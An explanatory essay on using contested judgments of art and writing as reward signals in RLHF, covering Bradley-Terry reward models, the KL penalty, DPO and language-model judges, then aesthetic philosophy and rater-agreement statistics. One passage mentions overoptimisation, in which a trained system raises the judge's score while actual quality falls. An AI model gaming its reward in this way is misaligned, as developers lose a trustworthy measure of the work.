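# Contested taste as a training target: can a judge's idea of good art or writing be trusted as a reward?

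## How a verdict on quality becomes a reward

Developers of systems that write text or make images often end training with a stage in which a judge assesses the system's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the system to improve the assessment. The judge can be a person, a statistical model of people's choices, or a general language model instructed to evaluate the outputs. The number the algorithm tries to raise is called the reward. For a poem, story or picture, the reward depends on somebody's idea of what makes such a work good. A judge's standard is the set of criteria, stated or not, that the judge uses to rank works. A standard is contested when competent judges reject it or apply it differently and have no agreed way to settle the dispute.

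The best-known version of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives as its main reference a 2017 experiment in which Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from people's comparisons of clips of play. Researchers then applied the method to summarising text and following instructions, and ChatGPT made it famous. RLHF suits goals that people can recognise more easily than define, so literary quality is an obvious candidate.

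### Two poems about a goldfish

In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT running GPT-4o, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both returned three rhymed quatrains under the same title. Poem 1 rhymes in couplets and states outright that walls cannot dim the fish's hopes and that an ocean grows in her heart. Poem 2 rhymes only alternate lines and builds on the saying that a goldfish remembers for three seconds, so every lap of the bowl feels new. Lambert asks which is better and how anyone would tell, and contrasts this with asking who the president of the United States is. Readers may well choose poem 1 for its regular metre and warmth, or poem 2 for its idea.

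In training, the two poems would normally come from the system that developers want to improve, called the policy, which gives each possible output a probability. The policy produces two outputs for one request, a judge picks one, and the outputs and the recorded choice form a preference pair. Practitioners like to collect pairs from the current model or its close relatives because models differ in their phrasing habits, though Lambert concedes that the need for this is not well documented. Image services gather the same kind of record from their customers. Midjourney shows several pictures for each request, and Lambert reports that such companies train on which picture the user selects.

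A preference pair may leave out part of what the judge thought. Some collection forms let a judge mark how much better one work is, on a scale of five or eight points, but trainers usually reduce the mark to a winner and a loser. Meta's Llama 2 team kept this margin in its calculations, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains. The verdict is also relative to the works shown, so a judge may pick one poem while thinking both are dull.

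### From picks to scores

A reward model takes a request and a work and returns one number. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a score. To connect scores with choices, trainers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(poem 1 preferred to poem 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two poems. Suppose 100 judges read the goldfish poems and 70 prefer poem 1. The odds are 70 to 30, and the formula sets the difference between the scores equal to the logarithm of the odds: r₁ − r₂ = ln(70/30), or about 0.85. An even split would give a difference of 0, and a 90 to 10 split would give about 2.2.

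Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the judges' observed choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −ln P(chosen work preferred). If the model scores the two poems equally, the average loss over the 100 verdicts is ln 2, about 0.69. Scoring them 0.85 apart reduces the average to its minimum of about 0.61, which is still above zero because at least 30 judges disagree with either ranking. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a treatment of the mathematics behind image generators, describes the same process for pictures, in which training adjusts the reward model's predicted win rates until they match those in the data.

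The formula uses only the difference between two works' scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that adding the same amount to the scores of all works written for one request changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that training aims for. A reward model's score of 3 for a goldfish poem therefore can't be compared with its score of 2 for an elegy written for a different request. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes, a single score can also express only transitive preferences (if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C), and a difference of 0.85 looks the same whether 100 readers waver between two works or 70 firmly prefer one and 30 the other.

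The example uses 100 verdicts on one pair for simplicity. A dataset usually lists many requests, each with a winner and a loser, and the reward model learns from them what the judges tend to favour. It then scores poems that no judge has read. Poem 1's score depends on which other works the judges compared and which features of the winners the model learned.

### From scores to a trained policy

Now the policy writes new poems, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring poems become more probable. Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is then

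average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the outputs that the policy now produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new probability and its starting probability, and it is zero when the policy has not changed. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may lose its variety and settle on a single high-reward answer.

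This objective has an exact solution, in which

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

This is because the objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence of the policy from this distribution, so it is highest when the two are the same.

How often the trained policy writes each goldfish poem depends heavily on β. If the starting model writes both poems equally often and the score difference is still 0.85, a policy trained with β at 1 produces poem 1 and poem 2 in a ratio of 70 to 30, matching the judges' split. With β at 0.5 the ratio is about 84 to 16. With β at 0.1 it is about 4,800 to 1, so the policy almost never writes poem 2, though three judges in ten preferred it. An engineer, not the judges, sets β, generally by checking which value gives good results on some test, and this choice determines how far the majority's taste displaces the alternative. The starting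 model also matters, because a poem whose starting probability is zero stays at zero however highly the judge would have scored it.

Some trainers leave the penalty out. Lambert reports that several teams training models to reason dropped it as their runs grew longer, since rewards for correct answers are harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also set β to zero when a language model supplied the scores, because they saw no benefit from the penalty. As β approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the top-scoring output, so only the length of the run and the limits of the algorithm restrain the policy. The danger is overoptimisation, in which the judge's score keeps rising after the quality of the work has begun to fall.

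Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to skip the separate reward model, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They solve the formula above for the reward, which equals β times the logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its starting probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the request. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so trainers can adjust the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen work relative to the rejected work. DPO saves computation, but it still relies on the same judges' verdicts, Bradley–Terry assumption and β.

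### Machine judges and rubrics

Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while model data have little noise but a strong bias. Replacing human judges with a model is therefore awkward when the standard is contested, because people can easily mistake the model's consistent bias for a consensus.

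A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare works. An influential prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, tells the model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to disregard the length and order of the answers, and to finish with a verdict for A, B or a tie. The prompt doesn't define creativity, so when the judge compares the two goldfish poems, its idea of creativity comes from its own training.

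A judge can score each output separately or compare outputs in pairs. Liu and colleagues mostly had their judges give each output a whole number from 0 to 9, because scoring takes fewer judgments. Their training algorithm samples eight outputs for a request and rewards each one according to how far its score is above or below the average of the eight. Scoring them takes eight judgments, whereas comparing every pair takes 28. But a ten-point scale is coarse, and two competent goldfish poems may both get a 7, so the algorithm can't learn from any difference between them. To make finer distinctions, Liu and colleagues replaced the single number with an average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. Comparing outputs avoids the question of what a 7 means, but the judge may favour whichever work comes first.

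A generative reward model writes out its reasons before it gives its choice. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, built one for stories at Alibaba. Professional screenwriters had recorded which story continuation they preferred in each of more than 4,000 pairs, but not why. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then analyzed and judged each pair twice, the second time with the order of the stories swapped. The team kept an analysis for the first round of training only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's preference, which left about 1,400 pairs. That count does not show how many pairs failed this test because Gemini contradicted itself and how many failed because it consistently disagreed with the screenwriter. The remaining pairs went into a second round, along with new pairs on which several language models agreed in both orders.

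The finished judge matched the human choice in 68% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing, and the team used it to train a story-writing model. Much of the process between the screenwriters' standard and this reward was automated. Gemini wrote the reasons, and the added pairs were ones on which models readily agreed.

Developers can also state part of the standard in advance with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge scores one by one. A language model usually writes the rubric for each request. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some of its ten criteria are nearly mechanical, such as naming exactly five artefacts, while others require engaging language that stimulates curiosity. A rubric for the goldfish request could check whether the poem is short, whether it concerns a goldfish and whether the fish is optimistic,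 but both poems pass on all three. To separate them, the rubric would need a criterion such as freshness of imagery, and a weight for it against regularity of metre. The readers who split 70 to 30 would probably split again over that weight.

### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a judge of this kind. Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final figure from the model's answer, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1 if they match. For code, a program runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs and rewards it if every test passes. Software can also verify each step of a formal proof. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is behind much of the recent progress in machine reasoning. People can still dispute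 whether a test covers enough cases, but they can settle the dispute by writing more tests.

*StoryAlign* (2026) explains that the method does not carry over to stories because writing lacks standard solutions, and Li and colleagues call the notion of a single ground truth meaningless in creative work. But a single request can combine requirements that a program can check with qualities that it cannot. Lambert also gives a goldfish prompt with the added condition that every sentence begin with the letter g. A program can check that condition perfectly but cannot tell whether the poem is any good. Some developers of writing models make use of the checkable part. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), which presents a Bradley–Terry reward model for writing, obtains better and worse examples by dropping some of the requirements in a request. This trains a judge to notice whether a writer has followed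 instructions, which matters to anyone who commissions writing, but it does not settle which of two poems that follow the instructions deserves the higher score.

### Three questions about trust

Asking whether a judge of art or writing can be trusted as a reward combines three questions, and readers can easily mistake evidence on one for evidence on another.

A judge may not give the same verdict twice. A person may choose poem 1 in the morning and poem 2 after reading fifty more goldfish poems, and a language model may favour whichever poem comes first. Repeating the comparison, or swapping the order as Li and colleagues did, tests for this without requiring any view about what makes a poem good.

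To be useful as a reward, a verdict must track something worth aiming at. A judge who always picked the longer poem would be perfectly consistent but of little use. People who disagree about poetry will also disagree about what the verdict should track. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues that the raters limit how good the reward can be, and that preferences from non-experts cannot certify expert quality. The argument depends on experts being the authority on good writing, but it gives a reader who simply likes the more popular goldfish poem no reason to accept that.

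A judge's verdict may stop tracking quality once a system is trained to please the judge. Measuring the judge's agreement on a fixed set of works does not settle whether this happens, since training leads the system to produce works unlike any in the set. Liu and colleagues compared judges that reason in writing before scoring with judges that score at once, measuring both against a reference judge, a larger model whose verdicts they treated as correct. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge were much closer in how well they agreed with the reference judge on a fixed test set, but the systems trained against them behaved very differently.

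## What a judgment of art or writing could be right about

Liu and colleagues could measure their judges' accuracy because they had first decided whose verdicts counted as correct. Anyone who calls a judge of stories accurate makes the same kind of decision, often without stating it. Philosophers have long disputed whether there is any fact that a verdict on a story could get right, and their positions lead to different advice for someone building a reward.

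Suppose a request for a short story about a widower emptying his wife's wardrobe produces two versions, one spare and one ornate. In the spare version, the man folds clothes, puts one coat back on its hanger and makes tea, all in short sentences, and the word "grief" never appears. The ornate version has long sentences full of comparisons, and each dress reminds him of the summer his wife wore it. Two experienced, widely read critics compare them. Ruth ranks the spare story first because she thinks the writer of the ornate one tells readers what to feel. Martin ranks the ornate story first because he thinks the spare one's restraint is an affectation that writers copy from one another. Neither changed their ranking after hearing the other's reasons.

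### Hume's true judges

Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) begins with two common-sense views that conflict. One is the proverb that it is useless to dispute about tastes. On this view, beauty exists only in the mind, and a feeling cannot be mistaken because it refers to nothing beyond itself. The other is that it is absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet, as Milton's equal. Hume observes that people forget the equality of tastes when two works differ greatly in quality and accept it when the works seem nearly equal. Many preference pairs will be close cases, because the same model usually wrote both works.

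Hume places beauty in the mind but holds that some people judge it better than others. He argues that certain qualities in objects naturally please people, and that our faculties are similar enough for the same qualities to please us generally when those faculties are sound. Similarly, a man with a fever does not trust his palate, and a thing's true colour is the one it has in daylight to a healthy eye. A standard of taste can therefore come from the feelings of people whose faculties are sound.

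He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other good apart from a hint of iron. The company laughs at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key proves that the kinsmen perceived something real, but not that a trace of iron makes wine worse. A reader could likewise notice every comparison in the ornate story and still not know whether there are too many.

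Hume says a true judge has five qualities. Good sense lets a critic see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose. Delicacy is the ability to perceive every ingredient, however faint or mixed with others. Practice sharpens perception, and it includes returning to the same work, since a first reading is hurried and confused. Comparing works from different ages and nations teaches the critic how much praise each deserves. Freedom from prejudice means setting aside any friendship or enmity with the author and taking the point of view of the intended audience. Few people have all five qualities, and for Hume the standard of taste is the joint verdict of those who do.

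Someone paid to compare two stories after one quick reading is unlikely to meet these conditions. Hume warns of a florid beauty that pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly complains that AI prose repeats easy techniques, which work in moderation, until discerning readers tire of them. If this is right, quick comparisons may reward the ornate story for effects that the judge would value less on a second reading. Neither Hume nor the post measures how much less.

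Hume's other source of evidence is time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in the Paris and London of Hume's day. A bad poet may be popular for a while because of authority or prejudice, but these differ from one place and century to the next, so admiration that outlasts them probably comes from the work. In training, a story has to be scored within seconds of being written, so the test of time could only help in choosing the judge that scores it.

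### Finding the judges

Hume's standard can look circular, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* traces through the scholarly literature. If good works are those that true judges endorse, and true judges are those who endorse good works, nobody can identify either. Hume can reply that people recognise true judges by the five marks, and that whether someone has these marks is a question of fact. Since Peter Kivy's work in the 1960s, commentators have tended to see a regress instead, because someone must still judge whether a critic's responses are delicate enough or rest on the right comparisons.

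The test of time offers another way to choose judges. People can pick critics by their response to works that have pleased many countries for centuries, then trust those critics on new works. A developer could similarly check whether a candidate judge ranks lasting works above forgotten ones from the same period. But schools and publishers help decide what lasts, even if Hume expected such influences to fade. A language model has also been trained on what generations of critics wrote about Homer, so it may reproduce the accepted ranking without being able to judge an unknown poem well.

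Some scholars hold that Hume's actual standard is a set of general rules of art. Hume states few of them, but Timothy Costelloe extracts from his remarks on poetry the rule that simplicity is preferable to excessive ornament. Martin can accept this rule, which seems to favour Ruth, and still deny that the ornament in the story is excessive. Hume noticed that everyone praises elegance and simplicity and condemns affectation, but that the agreement vanishes when critics turn to particulars. A panel of experts who all approve the same rubric may likewise agree only on its wording, and not on how it applies to a given work.

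It is also hard to tell whether popular verdicts on machine writing come from good judges. Chayka, in *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, describes a Times poll that asked readers to choose between passages from well-known literature and passages written by AI. Nearly half preferred the AI's. Perhaps AI can now write like Hilary Mantel, or perhaps, as Chayka suggests, the online environment has warped people's ability to exercise taste. Deciding between these explanations requires separate evidence about the readers.

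### Blameless differences

Hume says that even true judges may differ, because temperaments differ and every age and country has its own manners. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. His next examples are close to the widower stories: "Simplicity is affected by one; ornament by another." He calls such preferences innocent and unavoidable, and says that no standard can decide between them. Scholars dispute how far this goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some readings in which true judges are real people with leanings of their own, and others in which they are perfect evaluators who never disagree.

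But Hume thinks a critic is plainly wrong to approve of one style and condemn all the others. Martin's preference for ornate prose is blameless if he can still tell a fine spare story from a dull one, but he is prejudiced if he marks down every spare story. The preference pair is the same in both cases, since it records only that he chose the ornate story. A developer would need his verdicts on many pairs, including pairs of two spare stories, to learn which kind of critic he is.

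When critics differ blamelessly over two stories, the accurate record is a tie. With the usual penalty for drift, equal scores would preserve the starting model's balance between spare and ornate writing. But a reward model fitted to critics who mostly share Ruth's temperament would score the spare story higher, and training would make stories like the ornate one rarer even though nobody had found anything wrong with it.

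### Why care what ideal critics like?

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson raised a further problem in 2002. Even if people could identify ideal critics, his term for Hume's true judges, a reader who is happy with other books might ask why the critics' enjoyment should matter to anyone else. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) outlines his answer. Levinson holds that an artwork's value lies in its capacity to give rewarding experiences, and that ideal critics have the sensibilities to appreciate fully the masterpieces that have stood the test of time. Their preferences therefore show where the greater rewards are, and someone who wants those rewards has reason to become more like them. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste*, an essay on a personal website, draws on Levinson to argue that people want a standard in order to predict which works will please them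 most.

As a prediction, though, the critics' verdict applies to the reader someone could become with training. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, doubts that people can reliably know how an ideal version of themselves would respond to a work, because refinement changes a person's aesthetic character and appreciation draws on autobiography. A reader who never undergoes the training may find the critics' favourite boring. Stephanie Ross, in her book on critics (reviewed in PopMatters), argues more modestly that a critic must suit the particular person who wants advice. A developer who accepts this has no reason to look for one best panel of judges for all users.

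Levinson himself worried that if ideal critics share their preferences, people's tastes would become more alike as they approached the ideal. He replied that ideal critics would still have different histories, experiences of the same works, and favourites among works of equal value. Riggle objects that a person's history may cause a taste without being part of it, and that critics who prefer the same works across every genre probably experience them in similar ways. He also asks why a passing choice between equally good works should count as part of someone's aesthetic personality. Yet Riggle doubts that the worry refutes the ideal, because people may have non-aesthetic reasons for wanting a taste of their own.

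### Kant on demanding agreement

Kant, in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), separates the beautiful from the agreeable. Someone who enjoys Canary wine should say only that it is agreeable to him, and need not mind if others dislike it. But if he calls a poem beautiful, he expects everyone to agree. Kant explains this expectation by starting from the judge's own pleasure, which is disinterested, meaning that it does not depend on owning the object, using it or wanting it to exist. The judge therefore cannot trace the pleasure to a private need. He attributes it to the interplay of imagination and understanding, which all people share, and so demands their agreement. He cannot prove that he is right, however, because his judgment does not apply a rule or definition of beauty that could serve as a premise.

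On this account, Ruth may demand that Martin agree with her, but neither she nor a majority can argue him into it. Kant describes a young poet who believes his poem is beautiful, although the public and his friends do not. The poet should not give way merely because they outnumber him, though he may change his mind later, when practice has sharpened his judgment. Demanding agreement is also different from predicting it. If 70 of 100 critics choose the spare story, that helps predict what the next critic will choose, but it does not show that the other 30 ought to agree.

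A reward model produces forecasts of this sort. As far as anyone knows, it takes no pleasure in stories, so its score is not a judgment of taste in Kant's sense. The score may still be useful, but its value depends on how the raters who supplied the data made their choices. Raters who chose the story they expected most others to choose, or the one that best fitted the instructions, did not report judgments of beauty.

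Kant's account has returned in recent arguments about AI. In August 2026 the magazine Asterisk published an essay by the designer Celine Nguyen, in *Why We Like Things*, about the belief in Silicon Valley that taste will remain a human skill when machines do most of the producing. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told her that the belief is flawed, because language models already incorporate judgments of taste, from works of criticism to numerical ratings of answers. Nguyen admits that her own education resembles a model's, since she looked at a huge number of images and then received feedback from teachers and colleagues. She thinks the difference lies in selectivity and in apparently irrelevant influences, such as the pastries and music she came to love through a former girlfriend. Her literary evidence is only her own judgment that no story by the model she names has pleased her more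 than those of two writers she admires.

Nguyen follows Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant, in which a person who judges something beautiful considers how others might respond and can only try to win their consent, as people do in politics. Taste develops as people explain their preferences to one another. Nguyen rejects as too cynical the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's opposing view that tastes follow social class and that cultivating them means learning the codes of an elite. If Bourdieu is right, a search for judges with delicacy and practice may favor people with a certain upbringing. Arendt's view implies that a preference pair records a judgment without the explanation that might have persuaded someone else to share it.

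In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen compares appreciating art to playing a game, in which people try to win although the value lies in playing. People appreciating art try to reach a correct judgment, but the point is to work towards it, so copying an expert's answer defeats the purpose. This explains why it seems wrong to let a machine judge art for us. It is a weaker objection to using a machine's judgments to train a system, because that system's purpose is to produce works for others to appreciate.

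### Gallie's championship without a scoreboard

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, set out to show that two critics who argue for years without result can be having a genuine and rational dispute, even if no argument could ever end it, and need not be confused or merely expressing their temperaments. He imagined a championship in which the title belongs to whichever team plays best. The game resembles skittles, and each team has its own style, relying on speed, direction, height, swerve or spin. There are no official judges, and each team's supporters call it the champion and try to convert the rest. Bowker and Atkinson (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, describe this as a championship with no scoreboard.

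Gallie gives five conditions for an essentially contested concept. People must use it to credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to describe it in rival ways that rank those parts differently. It must also be open, meaning that new circumstances can unpredictably change what counts as an achievement. Finally, the concept's users must know that others contest their use and have some appreciation of the rival criteria. Two further conditions distinguish such a concept from one that is merely confused. All its users must acknowledge the authority of an original exemplar, such as an early team whose play they all try to carry on, and it must be plausible that their competition develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible.

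Art fits most of this list. "Art" is largely a term of praise. Critics have emphasized the work itself, the audience's response, the artist's aim, the tradition or the communication between artist and public, and no one can say in advance what kind of work will next count as art. Gallie concedes that the shared-exemplar condition fits less well because there are many independent artistic traditions, but he thinks it is usually clear which tradition people in a discussion are taking for granted. Ruth and Martin meet the condition if, for instance, they both revere Chekhov, she for his restraint and he for his feeling for atmosphere. If they revere no writer in common, they may be using "good story" for two different achievements.

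In Gallie's example, the supporters of rival teams can all recognise which team has the largest and loudest following. He calls this team the effective champions, a title that does not imply general agreement that it plays best. A reward model fitted to pooled choices identifies the effective champion among styles. Training then changes how often each style appears, which a crowd of supporters does not do. That could weaken the competition that Gallie thought might keep every style improving. He was cautious about this benefit and allowed that rivalry can sometimes frustrate an activity or do too much harm.

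Openness means that a reward model fitted to this year's verdicts can go out of date. Nguyen observes that good taste keeps shifting, and that a preference usually provokes a backlash once it becomes dominant. If the policy makes spare stories common, Ruth may grow tired of them, but the reward model will keep scoring them highly until someone collects new verdicts.

Gallie also explains how reasons can work without settling the dispute. He imagines a wavering supporter of one team who changes sides after a rival's superb performance brings out something he already valued in the exemplar. Firmer supporters feel the force of the performance but don't change sides. Given what the waverer already valued, his conversion is reasonable and not just a psychological event. A critic undecided between Ruth and Martin might be swayed in the same way after rereading the moment when the widower puts back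 the coat. Gallie admits that the whole dispute rests on differences of attitude that no argument can justify.

### Disagreement without fault

Perhaps neither critic has made a mistake. Kölbel (2003), in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines such a case as one where one person judges that p, another judges that not-p, and neither is at fault. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* uses the example of Bob, who says aubergines are tasty, and Margaret, who says they are not.

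There is a short argument that faultless disagreement is impossible. If it is true that the spare story is better, Martin has judged something false and is at fault. If it is not true, Ruth is at fault. So at least one of them has made a mistake. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about which story is better should accept this result. Micah Dugas compares disputes over facts to two people disagreeing about how much money is in a bank account, where at most one of them can be right. The argument fails if verdicts of taste are neither true nor false, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Hume. Contextualists and relativists accept that these verdicts can be true or false, but reject a different assumption in the argument.

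According to contextualists, what a verdict means depends on its context. Ruth means that the spare story is better by her standard, Martin means that it is not better by his, and both speak truly. But then they no longer seem to contradict each other, any more than two people do when one says "I am hungry" and the other says "I am not". *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement* points out that a contextualist could instead tie the standard to a community or tradition. Two members of the same tradition can then contradict each other, but one of them has misapplied the shared standard, so the disagreement is no longer faultless.

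Relativists hold that Ruth and Martin contradict each other, because one affirms and the other denies the same claim, but that the claim's truth varies with the standard by which someone assesses it. *Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* (2014) objects that when competent people disagree about a fact, it is at least sometimes irrational for them not to reconsider. Relativist faultless disagreement never requires either party to reconsider, which casts doubt on whether it is disagreement at all. If relativists are right, raters who meet to discuss their differences cannot conclude that one of them has the wrong standard merely because another uses a different one, though the meeting could still help a rater who had misread the story.

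Davis's *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers* revives divergentism, a view that Crispin Wright once argued for. On this view, two people with all the relevant information and the same standards can disagree without either having reasoned badly, even though only one of them is right. If divergentism is true of the widower stories, there is a fact about which is better, but giving the judges better information and training might not reveal it.

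Both sides appeal to what ordinary people think. Kölbel believes most people have the intuition that faultless disagreements exist, while philosophers since Hume and Kant have often assumed that common sense treats some verdicts on beauty as correct and others as mistaken. Florian Cova and colleagues tested this assumption in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (2019), with more than 2,000 respondents in 19 countries. Answers varied considerably between countries, but most respondents did not treat their own aesthetic judgments as right or wrong independently of whether others disagreed. This is evidence against Kant's account of what people ordinarily claim, though the respondents could be mistaken. It also doesn't show that they are relativists, since someone who thinks verdicts on beauty are neither true nor false could give the same answer.

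### Three ways to read the same labels

If 100 critics compare the widower stories and 70 choose the spare one, a developer's next step should depend on what those 70 verdicts are evidence of.

If one story is in fact better than another, each critic's verdict is fallible evidence of which one is better, and more verdicts help. Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), if each critic is right with probability 0.6 and their errors are independent, the majority verdict of 11 critics is right about 75% of the time, and that of 101 critics about 98%. But critics who all learned to distrust adjectives in the same workshops do not make independent errors, so adding more of them makes the result look more certain without making it more accurate. Under divergentism, the critics who are right might not outnumber those who are wrong.

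If the joint verdict of true judges sets the standard, three qualified critics can outweigh the other 97, and the main task is to choose those three. A developer could use Hume's marks to test critics without assuming which verdicts are right. The developer could plant a small flaw in a story, like the key in the barrel, and see who notices it, or ask critics to judge again after a second reading and see whose preferences last. Such tests can exclude careless judges, but if Ruth and Martin both pass, the results give no reason to prefer one's judgment over the other's.

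If verdicts are true only relative to a standard, the reward must be defined relative to one too. In the notation of the Bradley–Terry model, a story's score changes from r(story) to r(story, standard). Suppose three-quarters of the 100 critics share Ruth's standard and choose the spare story nine times in ten, while the rest share Martin's and choose it one time in ten. On average, the spare story would win 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, of the verdicts. If only a quarter of the critics shared Ruth's standard, it would win 30%, and a reward model that gives each story a single score would reverse its ranking even though no critic had changed their mind. Collecting more verdicts from the same pool would only give a more precise measure of the mix of standards in it.

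A 70 to 30 split is compatible with all three readings. Repeating the comparison would not decide between them, because a prejudice can be as firm as a blameless preference. A better test is to point out a detail that a critic missed and see whether his ranking changes. If Martin changes his, he had probably made an error of the kind Hume describes. If he sees everything Ruth sees and still prefers the ornate story, the case for a difference of standards is stronger, though someone who believes there is a single fact about which story is better can still say that he gives the details the wrong weight.

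Stating a standard lets other people dispute it, though it does not make the standard good. Nguyen gives the example of Gordon Lish, the fiction editor who cut most of Raymond Carver's stories to about half their intended length and made Carver famous as a minimalist. Lish imposed a similar style on other writers, and the critic Sven Birkerts could attack the results as the "School of Gordon Lish". If a system is trained on pooled verdicts, readers may notice that its stories are all spare but be unable to find out whose preference made them so.

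## How far readers and viewers agree, and how expertise changes the ranking

If 70 of 100 critics prefer one story and 30 prefer the other, two critics picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Researchers who collect judgments of art and writing usually report this kind of agreement rate, corrected for chance. The rate alone cannot explain why judges differ, but combined with other evidence it can help distinguish careless judging from differing standards.

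### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. It makes judges look more alike than they are, because two people who decided by tossing coins would agree half the time. In the table below, two judges each compared 100 pairs of stories, with one spare and one ornate story per pair.

| | B picks spare | B picks ornate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
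| A picks spare | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| A picks ornate | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The judges agree on 70 pairs. Each picks the spare story half the time, so luck alone would make them agree on 50 (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5). Cohen's kappa measures how far they get from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

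Two judges would agree on about 70 of 100 pairs if they shared a settled view on 40 and tossed coins over the other 60, since the coins would match about half the time.

Chance agreement rises when one option is more popular. If two judges each picked the spare story in 80 of 100 pairs, they would be expected to agree on 68 pairs by chance, and 70% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.06. Percentage agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges picked each option.

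Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to larger panels by averaging over all pairs of judges who saw the same work. Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing verdicts, and on a rating scale it can treat a one-point gap as less serious than a four-point gap. For a two-way choice that every judge has made, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost identical.

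### Carelessness, unclear criteria and different standards

Two judges can disagree because one of them skimmed the stories or clicked at random. They may also have understood the question differently, if one took "better" to mean more original and the other more enjoyable. Or they may have read closely and answered the same question by different standards, like Ruth and Martin, who kept their opposite rankings after hearing each other's reasons. More attention would prevent the first kind of disagreement and a clearer question the second, but neither would make Ruth and Martin agree.

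Asking people to judge the same works twice helps separate stable differences in taste from random slips. Suppose readers compare 100 pairs, then compare them again some weeks later. Each reader repeats her own verdict on 90% of the pairs, but any two readers match on only 60%. If they shared one standard and differed only through random slips, two readers would match about as often as one reader matches herself, so the gap between 90% and 60% points to stable differences. With both options equally common, kappa is 0.8 for a reader against herself and 0.2 for one reader against another. Dividing 0.2 by 0.8 gives 0.25, an estimate of how well the readers' settled preferences would agree without the slips. If readers repeated only 62% of their own verdicts and still matched each other on 60%, slips would account for nearly all the disagreement between them.

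A repeat rate can be low because a reader was careless or because they were unsure what "better" meant, among other reasons. More time or better pay should make a careless reader more consistent, and a definition should help an unsure one. Unclear criteria can also go unnoticed when repeat rates are high, because two readers may each consistently apply a different meaning of "better". In that case, a definition should make them agree more with each other. If readers still disagree after careful reading, a clear question and a second round, the most likely explanation is that they have different standards.

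People who repeat a judgment after a day may remember their first choice, and after a year their taste may have changed. Many studies also allow no ties, so a reader who likes two stories equally will look inconsistent even though her opinion has stayed the same.

### Shared and private taste in pictures

The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp used repeated ratings to study faces in *Once More: Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2006). Earlier researchers had concluded that people largely share a standard of attractiveness, because the average ratings of a panel were highly reliable. Hönekopp pointed out that a reliable average does not require individuals to agree. If r is the typical correlation between two people's ratings, the reliability of the average of k people is

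k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the average correlation between two panel members' ratings is only 0.25, the average rating from a panel of 30 has a reliability of 0.91. Another panel of 30 from the same population would then produce nearly the same average, though any two members would often differ.

Hönekopp divided the variation in ratings of faces into shared taste (what raters have in common), private taste (how one rater consistently differs from the others), and a remainder that changes when the same person rates a face again. In three experiments, private taste accounted for about as much of the variation as shared taste.

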